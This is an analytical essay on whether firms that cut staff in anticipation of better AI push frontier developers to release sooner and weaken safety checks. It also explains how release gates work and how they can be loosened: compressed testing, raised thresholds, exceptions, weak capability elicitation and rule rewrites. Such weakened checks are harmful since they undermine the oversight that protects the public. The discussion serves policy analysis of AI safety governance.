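# Customers' bets on future AI capabilities and the pressure on developers to release

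## The claim that customers' plans affect release decisions

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before they release a new model, they test it for dangerous abilities and build safeguards against misuse, which takes time. Some customers have already cut staff, stopped hiring or rebuilt departments because they expect AI to soon do work that it cannot yet do well enough, and they lose money if the model they are counting on comes late. It is an open question whether this pushes developers to release sooner, and to relax their safety checks to do so. Rival developers, investors and governments also put pressure on release decisions, and some customers ask for more caution.

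WiseTech Global, an Australian maker of logistics software, has a plan roughly like this. In *WTC reaffirms FY26 guidance & accelerates AI transformation* (2026), a February announcement to the Australian stock exchange, the company said it expected to shrink its product development and customer service teams by up to half. That meant cutting about 2,000 jobs in stages into the financial year ending in June 2027, with other departments to be included later. WiseTech thought the costs of making the cuts would probably cancel out any savings at first. By late August it had cut about 1,700 jobs, roughly a quarter of its workforce, according to Michael West Media's *Local tech company defends AI job cuts as revenue soars* (2026).

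WiseTech's customers still send in questions, but fewer people are there to answer them. How much the company now needs from an AI developer depends on how far the cuts exceed what its current tools can cover. AAP's *AI writing on the wall as WiseTech to cut 2000 coders* reported that WiseTech would concentrate on jobs where it had already seen AI raise efficiency dramatically, so a good part of the plan may rest on existing models. Suppose, though, that a support department of 100 people has a model that can do the work of 30 of them, and the firm dismisses 50. The other 20 dismissals depend on a model that no developer has released. The firm then needs a developer to release one that can handle the harder cases before the backlog drives its customers away.

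Cutting those 20 jobs is a capability bet, meaning a costly commitment by a customer that pays off only if a better model than today's arrives in time. A firm that only intends to buy next year's model has not made such a bet, since it can wait and carry on as before. Dismissals are difficult and expensive to reverse because the firm has to find, hire and train people again. *Replacing workers with AI?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the people they laid off because of AI, and will pay far more to do it.

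### Four links

The claim that such bets affect safety is a chain:

1. Firms make capability bets.
2. Because of those bets, a late model costs the firms more than it otherwise would.
3. The frontier developer feels that cost, for instance because it might lose contracts.
4. The developer loosens its release gate, meaning the tests, safeguards and sign-offs that a model must pass before customers can use it.

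Each link can fail while the others hold. First, executives may reconsider a bet before they make it. According to MacRumors' *Apple Reportedly Planned to Replace 5,000 Support Employees With AI* (2026), Apple considered dismissing about 5,000 support employees, believing that AI phone and web agents could take over some of their work, but then put the plan on hold indefinitely. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) concludes from a survey of executives that some companies do cut staff in anticipation of AI. But only 21% of the 275 customer service leaders in a Gartner survey had cut agents because of AI, according to *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026).

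A customer may also lose little if its bet fails. Allianz Partners, a travel insurance and assistance company, planned to cut 1,500 to 1,800 jobs, probably in call centres, over 12 to 18 months, according to the press reports in Insurance Journal's *Allianz Unit Discussing Call Center Jobs Cuts in AI Transition* (2025). The company declined to comment on job cuts at the time, but by July 2026 its chief executive, Tomas Kunzmann, had confirmed them, according to the OECD's *Allianz to Cut Up to 1,800 Jobs Due to AI Automation* (2026). A firm with a schedule that long can slow down if the software disappoints, so it loses little when a model comes three months late.

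Even a large loss falls first on the customer. A developer that charges by use loses only the fees for the work its customer could not yet hand over, and those fees may be a small fraction of the wages the customer hoped to save. The developer comes under more pressure only if the customer complains, threatens to leave, or has a contract that makes delay expensive for the developer.

A developer under real pressure to release a model can respond without changing its release criteria. It can hire more testers or run tests in parallel. It can also give the model to a few selected users first and widen access later, or release it late.

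Someone who gave each link a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, would give the whole chain a 24% chance. But the links are matters of degree, and this calculation treats each one as a yes or a no. A developer with thousands of business customers faces many small pressures that add up, and even a few days less testing would count as a weaker gate.

### What a release gate consists of

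A gate usually starts with capability tests. Testers try to find out whether the model could, for example, help people with only basic scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon, or break into computer networks. If it could, the developer adds safeguards against misuse, such as filters, called classifiers, that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and controls on who may use the model with fewer restrictions. People then attack the safeguards to see what still gets through, a practice called red-teaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes much the same order as common among developers, with capability tests before the safeguards and then an analysis of the remaining risk or a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable.

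Outside organisations do some of the testing, but their position is weak because developers give them access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often share a single connection to the model with capped usage, which rules out large experiments before release. A tester who insists on another month risks not being invited to test the next model.

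The last step is sign-off. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed the risks adequately. The officer also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, so Anthropic has at least one formal step where someone responsible for safety reviews agreements with customers.

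These steps mostly follow from a frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules that tie levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The core of a framework is a set of if-then commitments to have particular protections in place if a model has particular capabilities. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI undertakes not to release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. This commitment depends heavily on what counts as sufficient, which OpenAI decides. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that "High" means the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. For "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development.

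Anthropic now promises less than it used to. It plans to keep one set of safeguards whatever other companies do, and it recommends a more demanding set for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following that set unilaterally. It has added regular risk reports, which the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve whenever the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. A report must have outside review if the model is "highly capable" and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the capability condition a very high bar. The reports come out every three to six months rather than with each model, so a model's release does not normally depend on outside review.

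*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many of the companies left themselves discretion over serious steps such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Most did not document having an executive responsible for risk, a post that other dangerous industries have partly to keep commercial pressure out of safety decisions. The scores cover what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives the documents some legal force, although it is still unclear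 what counts as a violation.

### How a developer can loosen a gate

The simplest way to release a model sooner is to shorten its testing. Some outside testers told Axios in the summer of 2026 that they were getting far less time with new models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Every step of the testing still takes place, so readers of the published results may not be able to tell how rushed it was.

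A developer can also raise the threshold, so that a model has to be more dangerous before the stricter safeguards apply, or narrow the test by checking fewer risks or checking them less thoroughly. A model can score low on a dangerous task because the testers did not work hard enough to draw out its best performance. In its policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its early evaluations had lacked basic techniques for this, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, but judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

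An exception leaves the rule and the test in place but exempts one model or one customer from them. Some exceptions are sensible. For instance, Anthropic exempts certain trusted users from its filters. But a customer with a deadline has an obvious reason to ask for an exception, and the public would rarely hear about it.

Finally, the developer can rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did in February 2026 and as OpenAI was doing in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Rewriting a rule doesn't necessarily weaken it. The Anthropic employee who led the company's rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. When Anthropic had earlier lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, it said it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.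 That is plausible, but a company that wanted more leeway would give the same sort of reason. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification, and they argue that outsiders cannot easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation unless companies log and explain their changes.

### Customers and the other sources of pressure

Demand-side pressure comes from customers' own need for a model. From outside it looks much like competition, since in both cases the developer hurries to avoid losing business. But the two would respond differently if all developers slowed down together. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that asks the US government to back an international framework for such a slowdown. They say that no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive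 pressure", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported. A joint slowdown would remove most of that pressure, but a customer that had already dismissed its support staff would still lose money every month until the better model came.

The firm's position also depends on what it is waiting for. Supplier lock-in is dependence on one supplier, because switching to another's model would cost the firm a great deal. Frontier dependence is dependence on the next generation of models arriving, whichever developer makes it. A firm that has frontier dependence without lock-in will take its business to whoever delivers soonest, so its bet intensifies competition between developers. If the firm is locked in, its supplier can be late with less fear of losing it. This makes it difficult to measure customers' effect separately from that of competition, because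 the customers who are freest to leave put pressure on a developer mainly through its rivals.

Investors would want fast growth even if no customer had dismissed any workers, since roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios. Governments push both for and against rapid release. American policymakers fear that China will take the lead if the United States slows down alone. But after Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit long-hidden flaws in widely used software, the Trump administration began acting as the industry's gatekeeper.

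When developers explain their decisions in public, they talk mostly about rivals. Anthropic justified its 2026 policy rewrite by arguing that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It does not mention customers' deadlines in that argument, though it concedes elsewhere in the policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A company has little to gain from announcing that a large customer was in a hurry, so its silence is only weak evidence that none was.

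## Firms that reorganise before the technology is ready

The pressure customers can put on developers depends first on how many customers have bet on future AI capabilities. In surveys by several organisations, between 9% and 99% of executives said they were cutting staff because of AI or planned to. Much of that variation comes from differences in the questions.

Davenport and Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries in December 2025. About 60% of the organisations had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, according to HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*. Another 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in use, according to CFOtech Asia's *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (2026). The researchers divided the first figure by the second and concluded that anticipatory cuts, "actual or planned",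 were thirty times as common as cuts from real implementation. But the 60% includes small cuts and some that firms had only planned, so the true ratio is probably much lower. Even at three to one, firms would be cutting jobs in anticipation of AI much more often than because of AI already in use.

There are other reasons to be cautious about this survey. Press accounts differ on how many organisations had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of AI. HCAMag reports 90%, and CFOtech Asia reports almost 60%. Scaled Agile, a training company, helped produce the research and put the ratio in the headline of its press release, *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value*. The survey also found that firms get more out of AI if they train their staff.

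In January and February 2026, KPMG, a consultancy, surveyed 100 chief executives of American companies with revenue above $500 million and got almost the opposite result. Only 9% planned to reduce their workforce that year because of AI, while 55% expected AI to make them hire more, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). In a larger global survey by KPMG in the summer of 2025, 35% said they were planning cuts in some areas over the next two to five years. A chief executive who plans to close one department in 2028 and hire for two others could truthfully report planned cuts in the global survey but no planned reduction in the American one. The 99% figure comes from another consultancy, Mercer, and is the share of chief executives preparing to cut staff because of AI and automation, according to Tech.co's *Study: 99% of CEOs Are Preparing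 for AI-Fueled Layoffs*. It is little use for counting commitments, because "preparing" could mean almost anything.

The best guide to the scale of job cuts from AI is a survey of 734 financial executives that Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta ran near the end of 2025, because it measured expected changes in employment and weighted the answers to represent the whole American economy. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the executives said AI would replace no roles at their company, 44% described roles that it would replace, and 6% were unsure. The survey results imply a net loss of about 502,000 jobs to AI in 2026, less than 0.4% of the total, with a margin of error of about 240,000 either way. Firms with at least 500 employees expected to shrink their workforce by 0.7%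 because of AI, while smaller firms expected to grow slightly. Because the estimate is net, hiring at some firms hides part of the cuts at others. It also combines jobs that today's AI can do with jobs that firms are cutting before AI can do them.

Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025, all at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue that were already testing or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, but this figure covers only companies of that kind, and some of the automation was of older types. Companies with high returns from the technology had cut staff about as often as those with modest or negative returns. If firms waited for evidence that AI worked before cutting staff, we would expect those with high returns to have cut more often. Most of the cuts seem to have been small. Helen Poitevin, an analyst who worked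 on the study, described them as "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts", according to Angelo's *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (2026).

Firms also drop many of their plans. In the summer of 2025, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisation within a year, but only 14% of the following year's respondents reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). Vanessa Parli of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told CIO Dive that expected reductions had also exceeded actual ones in the past. Executives have not become more cautious, and 39% of McKinsey's 2026 respondents expect cuts in the coming year. Abandoned plans put no pressure on developers, so surveys of firms' intentions overstate that pressure.

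On this evidence, a large share of big firms have probably trimmed hiring or made small cuts partly because of what they expect from AI, and a much smaller share have made large cuts.

### Four companies that moved early

Jack Dorsey's payments company, Block, made one of the deepest cuts in February 2026, when it dismissed more than 4,000 people, about 40% of its workforce, according to Angelo's *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (2026). Dorsey said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary, and predicted that "within the next year, the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion". If he was right about Block, the models it already had were good enough, so it was not betting on future capabilities and a delay to the next model would do it little harm. But few companies have reported savings on that scale from AI. If Dorsey overestimated what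 current models could do, Block now needs better ones, whether or not it meant to bet on them.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in June 2025 that wide use of generative AI and agents would shrink the company's corporate workforce in the coming years (*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, 2026). In October, Amazon dismissed 14,000 middle managers while preparing for more advanced AI with a "leaner" workforce (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs to AI*, 2025). The forecast and the cuts together look like a bet on future AI capabilities, but Jassy told investors within days that the cuts were mainly about the company's culture and not really driven by AI, at least not yet. Amazon also trains its own AI models, so it is not a typical customer.

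Klarna, a Swedish payments company, all but stopped hiring in late 2023. Early the next year it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again, though it kept the assistant. Klarna had shrunk mainly by not replacing people who left, so it had to hire new staff to reverse course.

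Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision faster. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to take calls. The staff's union objected that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologised, said that the jobs had not been redundant, and let the employees keep them. It suffered mainly embarrassment, because it noticed the mistake within about a month, while the employees were still easy to find.

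Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both believed that they already had AI good enough for the work. When it fell short, both went back to using people rather than waiting for the next model. Abdel-Fattah (2026) writes in *Fired by AI, Rehired by Reality* that a growing number of organisations have been reassessing aggressive automation since mid-2025. HCAMag reported on research by Careerminds, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, in which nearly a third of employers said they had rehired for between 25% and 50% of the roles they had cut, and another 35.6% had rehired for more than half. Some said that the AI tools had needed more human judgment than they expected. This matters a good deal for the claim about release decisions, because a disappointed firm that can hire people back has an alternative to pressing its supplier for a better model, and many firms seem to have taken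 it.

### How hard each commitment is to undo

Leaving a vacancy unfilled is the easiest commitment for a firm to take back, and probably the most common. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026, projected American white-collar employment from its growth between 2005 and 2019. The report was produced by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research organisation, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. There are about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with a projected 33.4 million or so. Employers have mostly not dismissed the missing 1.5 million workers. "They're not being hired in the first place," the researchers wrote, as quoted in Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026).

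The size of the gap depends heavily on the starting point. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the economist Gad Levanon extended the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 instead and estimated that roughly 3 million jobs were missing. AI may not be the main cause, since interest rates have risen and many employers overhired during the pandemic. The entry-level share of job postings does point towards AI. In industries that use AI widely, that share was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021 in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed. This evidence is not conclusive either, because technology companies, which use a lot of AI, also hired heavily during the pandemic.

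Levanon describes a manager who decides not to hire this quarter, then decides the same next quarter. This is a small bet, because if the expected model is late, the firm can advertise the job and will have lost only a few months of one person's work. A million such decisions could change the labour market while leaving hardly any firm in urgent need of a release.

A freeze on junior hiring becomes harder to undo the longer it lasts. Firms that take on no junior staff for three years will have nobody with three years' experience, and money cannot speed up the training. They can hire such people from competitors, unless the competitors stopped training too. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), 31.3% of managers expected to hire fewer entry-level workers over the next two years because of AI, and 5.5% expected to hire more. Among large firms in the information economy, 43% expected to hire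 fewer. Restarting junior hiring would be easy at the moment because there are plenty of applicants. Some recent American graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as hard as in a major recession, according to *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026). But the gap in the middle ranks would still take years to fill, and firms might come to depend on AI that can do the work of experienced staff.

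Dismissals are harder to reverse than a hiring freeze, and they take effect at once. The firm pays for severance and rehiring, and it loses what the dismissed people knew about its customers and systems. The size of the loss depends on how soon the firm notices its mistake. Commonwealth Bank could offer 45 people their own jobs back, but if a company dismisses thousands and changes its mind a year later, many of them will be working elsewhere.

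A firm that has also rebuilt its software and procedures around AI agents is in a worse position, because it has to restore the old way of working as well as the staff, and it may have switched off the old system. In Mercer's survey 98% of executives planned to redesign their organisation within two years, which suggests that many firms intend to do this. Most do not seem to have got far. KPMG's American chief executive, Tim Walsh, told Axios that companies need time to change long-standing practices, and that most could not yet see a return on the AI they had deployed. A firm can avoid supplier lock-in by building its new software to run on any developer's model, but it still has frontier dependence wherever the new procedures need better models than today's.

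Multi-year contracts with AI suppliers are binding, but a firm can lose no more than the fees, which are small for most firms. In the Duke and Federal Reserve survey, the median firm with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm $300,000, according to Baslandze and colleagues. Subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at the smaller firms and 54% at the larger ones, and a firm can stop buying many of these. About 30% of the larger firms planned to spend more than $1 million, and some of them will have signed long contracts, but $1 million would pay only a handful of skilled employees for a year. When a bet on future AI capabilities goes wrong, most of the damage comes from missing staff and rebuilt procedures, not the AI bill.

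### Is AI a pretext for ordinary cuts?

Many of the firms that blame AI might have cut the same jobs without it. Investors would rather hear that a company is preparing for AI than that it hired too many people or that sales are weak. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", a practice known as AI washing, though he thought that AI was displacing some workers too. An AI developer has its own reasons for not wanting the blame, but Forrester, a research firm with no such stake, also describes AI as a popular excuse for layoffs in *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?*

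Some firms cut jobs to help pay for AI, without necessarily expecting a model to do the work of the employees they lay off. Microsoft and Meta have said that they needed to reduce headcount to free up cash for their spending on AI, as Angelo reported. The best-known count of job cuts linked to AI, by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, relies on the reasons that employers give, so it may include cuts of this kind. The firm attributed about 55,000 American job cuts to AI in 2025, or 4.5% of the total, and another 49,135 in the first four months of 2026. The acceleration could reflect better models, more spending on data centres, or a greater tendency among employers to cite AI when they announce cuts.

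The timing also supports the sceptics. American white-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had reorganised anything around it. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how much people in each occupation used Anthropic's Claude models. They found no detectable effect on employment in the occupations that used AI most, although real wage growth there was 6.7% lower after 2023. Large-scale replacement should have reduced employment in those occupations. However, their data end before the large cuts of 2026, and a firm that cuts jobs in anticipation of better AI may well cut people who hardly use AI yet.

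Gartner's finding that cuts were unrelated to returns fits both explanations, because a firm using AI as an excuse and a firm betting on next year's model would both cut whether or not their current AI worked. If the new model is late, a firm that had too many people can manage without those it cut, but a firm that made a bet, or misjudged its current tools, runs short of staff and has to respond. The rehiring in the Careerminds research suggests that many firms had cut people they needed, although some may have expected demand to stay weak.

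The objection therefore weakens the first link but doesn't refute it. If, as a rough guess, half of the 502,000 jobs in the Duke and Federal Reserve estimate would have gone anyway, and current models can do half of the remaining work, then firms are counting on future models to replace about 125,000 jobs, or 0.1% of American employment. That is a small share of the economy, but the expected losses are concentrated in large companies, especially in finance and highly skilled services. A frontier developer has more reason to worry about losing a few such customers than about losing thousands of small ones.

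### Why firms do not wait

A firm that waited until it had seen a model work would avoid most of these risks. One reason to start earlier is that reorganising takes time. If redesigning a department takes a year, a firm that starts only when the right model comes out will be a year behind one that guessed correctly. Whether that head start is worth the risk depends on how likely the model is to be late and how much a delay would hurt the firm.

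Investors are another reason. Mark Ma, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies. In *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, Ma (2026) argues that managers who have spent heavily on AI come under pressure to show a return, and that cutting wages is a quick way to produce one. Some companies made the cuts first, to raise money for the investment. Block's share price jumped when it announced its layoffs, and other executives may hope for the same, although the average reaction to such announcements was close to zero. A chief executive who has publicly promised savings from AI also finds it harder to admit later that the technology is not ready, so even a promise made as a pretext for layoffs could become something like a real commitment.

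Executives also watch one another. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* describes firms under steady pressure from their peers to automate before competitors gain an advantage. When Dorsey predicted that most companies would follow Block within a year, he was also warning other executives that they might be late.

Competition can lead firms to cut too many jobs even when they all understand the consequences. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) show this in *The AI Layoff Trap*, using a model in which each firm in an industry decides what share of its tasks to hand over to AI. The firm saves the difference between a worker's wage and the cost of the AI, although each further task is harder to integrate than the last. But workers are also customers, so when they lose their jobs they spend less, and every firm in the industry sells less.

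One of the paper's examples has seven firms. AI costs 30% of the wage, dismissed workers recover 30% of their lost income from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. For every $100 in wages that a firm stops paying, it spends $30 on AI and saves $70. The dismissed workers have $70 less income, so they buy $35 less from the industry. The seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that dismissed the workers bears only $5 of it. Before integration costs, that firm gains $65, while the industry gains $35.

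Let s be the saving per task, ℓ the sales that the industry loses per task, and N the number of firms, and let k measure how quickly integration gets harder. Each firm then automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. If the firms could decide together, they would choose (s − ℓ)/k, which would earn them all more. In the example, with the wage and k both set to 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks when 35% would be best for all of them. The gap is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. It disappears for a monopolist, who bears the whole loss, and grows with the number of competitors. An agreement to automate less would not last, because a firm that broke it would keep its savings while most of the lost sales fell on the others.

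In this basic version, each firm would choose the same share whatever its rivals did, so none cuts because the others are cutting. In an extended version, where AI produces more per task than a person does, firms also fear falling behind. A firm that automates more than its rivals can take customers from them, but since they all do the same, the gains in market share cancel out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. The more productive the AI, the further the firms overshoot, so each better AI model gives them a reason to cut more deeply.

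The model explains why firms cut too many jobs, but not why they would cut them too soon, because it has a single period in which the AI is already available at a known cost. According to the paper, the model's telltale sign, profits falling during mass layoffs, would also require more displacement than has happened so far. The model predicts early cuts only if we add the assumptions that reorganising takes time and that the firms which finish first win customers. Each firm then has a reason to start before the AI it needs exists. If enough of them do, they will all be short of staff at the same time and waiting for the same few developers.

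## What a delayed model costs the customer and the developer

A firm that reorganises before the model it needs exists will have a head start if the model comes on time, but will lose money every month that the model is late. Economists have a theory of such investments, which a firm can postpone but cannot cheaply undo. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck wrote a well-known book on it in 1994.

Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) illustrates the value of waiting with an imaginary factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now brings an expected profit of $300. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price rises expects a profit worth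 $386 today. The chance to wait is worth the difference, $86, and a firm that builds now gives it up. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the income lost by waiting would outweigh the risk. Pindyck notes that hiring workers can be partly irreversible too.

Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gave the general rule that a firm should go ahead with a project only when delay would cost more than the firm expects to gain from new information. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) found that, under quite ordinary assumptions, a firm can do better by waiting until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

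### How sure a firm should be before it commits

Suppose a firm is thinking of rebuilding its support department around AI, and its figures are these:

- Reorganising costs $4m, and undoing it costs $6m.
- With today's model, the reorganised department loses $3m a year compared with the old one.
- With the next model, it gains $5m a year.
- A firm that waits for the next model needs a year to reorganise, so its gain starts a year after the model arrives.

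This example also assumes that the next model will arrive in exactly one year or never, and it ignores interest. If the model arrives, a firm that committed early has lost $3m in the first year and gains $5m in the second, while a firm that waited is still reorganising. Both pay the $4m, so the early firm ends up $2m ahead. If the model never arrives, the early firm has spent $4m, lost $3m and must pay $6m to go back, a total of $13m, while the firm that waited has lost nothing.

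If p is the probability that the model arrives, committing early breaks even when 2p = 13(1 − p). That gives p = 13/15, so the firm should be about 87% sure that the model will arrive before committing early.

The confidence required is that high mostly because the firm can wait. Suppose the gain lasts until six years from now, and the firm believes it must commit today or never. It then stands to make $18m if the model arrives (five years of gains, less the $4m and the $3m) and to lose $13m if it does not, so 42% confidence is enough to justify committing. At even odds, committing has an expected value of $2.5m, but waiting is worth $8m.

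Even if the firm could undo the reorganisation at no cost, the confidence it needs before committing would fall only from 87% to 78%. The value of the head start matters more. If finishing a year early also won the firm $11m of new business, even odds would be enough. Executives who commit with less than 87% confidence may be counting on a gain like that, or they may be overrating the model's chances. They may also be responding to investors.

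The calculation changes once a firm has committed. Suppose a year has passed without the model, which will now arrive either after one more year or never. If the firm waits and the model comes, it loses another $3m and then gains $5m in the year after. If it had gone back to the old way of working, it would have paid $6m to undo the reorganisation and $4m to repeat it, and gained nothing in that year, so waiting is better by $12m. If the model never comes, the firm pays the $6m either way, so waiting loses only another $3m. If q is the new probability that the model arrives, waiting breaks even when 12q = 3(1 − q), which gives 20%.

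So a firm that needed to be 87% sure before it started should carry on until its confidence drops below 20%. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that an effect outlasts its cause. A firm can get a lot of bad news about the next model and still be right to wait for it, even while it loses money and wants the developer to hurry. Many firms have rehired the staff they cut, presumably because going back cost them less than it would cost this firm, or because they had given up on the next model solving their problem.

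### Why better technology usually makes firms wait

Research on how firms adopt new technology makes capability bets look even stranger. *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (Balcer and Lippman, 1984) models a firm deciding when to buy a technology that improves from time to time. The firm buys the best version available once its own equipment has fallen far enough behind. If a long time passes without an advance, it may buy a version it had turned down before, because it no longer expects a better one soon.

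Expecting a big improvement makes a firm put off buying. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) found evidence that buyers take expected improvements into account. Firms have often been very slow to adopt new technology, and American steelmakers are a standard example in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002), a survey of this research. The basic oxygen furnace, a much better way of making steel, dates from 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964, and in 1968 it still accounted for only 12% of the country's capacity.

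A firm that makes a capability bet, however, buys today's technology to prepare for tomorrow's, and that preparation takes time. *Investment in technological innovations* (Grenadier and Weiss, 1997) models a similar situation, in which a firm faces a series of innovations and adopting the current one makes it better at using later ones. Depending on the circumstances, the firm may buy every innovation, skip one and take the next, buy early and then stop, or wait until a new version arrives and then buy the old one. If experience with today's AI models helps a firm use next year's, its early losses are partly spending on training. In the worked example, that would make the head start worth more than $2m.

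Competition gives firms another reason to adopt early, but it also reduces the reward for doing so. Hoppe describes a model by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole in which the first firm to adopt would earn more than the second. Each firm then tries to adopt slightly before the other, which pushes the date earlier until being first is no better than being second. A firm that values its head start at $13m may not have accounted for rivals making the same calculation.

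In another model that Hoppe reviews, a firm revises its estimate of a new technology's profitability as evidence comes in, and adopts the technology once it is confident enough. If the firm started out too optimistic, or its early results were misleading, it may adopt a technology that never becomes profitable.

### Which customers leave when a model is late

Each month the model is late, the committed firm loses $0.25m on its reorganised department and misses $0.42m of gains, about $0.67m in all. A firm that planned to start once the model arrived loses only the $0.42m, because its gains begin a month later but still end on the same date. The bet raises the cost of delay by 60%. The $4m the committed firm has already spent makes no difference, since a delay doesn't change it.

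Now suppose the developer delays its model by three months while a rival sells an equally good one. The delay would cost the committed firm $2.0m and the uncommitted firm $1.25m. Each firm will move to the rival if its switching cost, meaning what it must spend or lose to change supplier, is lower than its cost from the delay.

| Switching cost | Committed firm | Uncommitted firm |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1.25m | Leaves | Leaves |
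| $1.25m to $2.0m | Leaves | Stays |
| Above $2.0m | Stays | Stays |

The middle row is the only one in which the bet changes who leaves. If switching is cheap, the developer would lose both customers even if neither had bet. If switching is expensive, the developer keeps both. If no rival has an equally good model, neither customer can leave, however much the delay costs.

A longer delay widens the middle band and moves it up. For a six-month delay, the band runs from $2.5m to $4.0m. With a switching cost of $1m, the committed firm would leave if the delay were longer than about six and a half weeks, while the uncommitted firm would stay for a delay of up to ten. Each firm bases its decision on the delay it expects, so if the developer promises three months but the customer expects six, the customer will act on six.

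The table uses the same switching cost for both firms, which may well be wrong. A firm that has rebuilt its procedures around one developer's model has more to redo if it changes supplier. Suppose switching would cost that firm $2.5m but the uncommitted firm only $1m. Then the uncommitted firm leaves and the committed one stays, so the bet has made the customer easier for the developer to keep. Capability bets make customers more likely to leave only if they raise the cost of delay more than the cost of switching.

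### Leaving, complaining and lock-in

Disappointed customers can take their business elsewhere or stay and press for improvement. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit immediately reduces the supplier's revenue, whereas voice works only if someone at the supplier listens, which is more likely when the customer could leave later. Hirschman also pointed out that easy exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most are often the first to leave.

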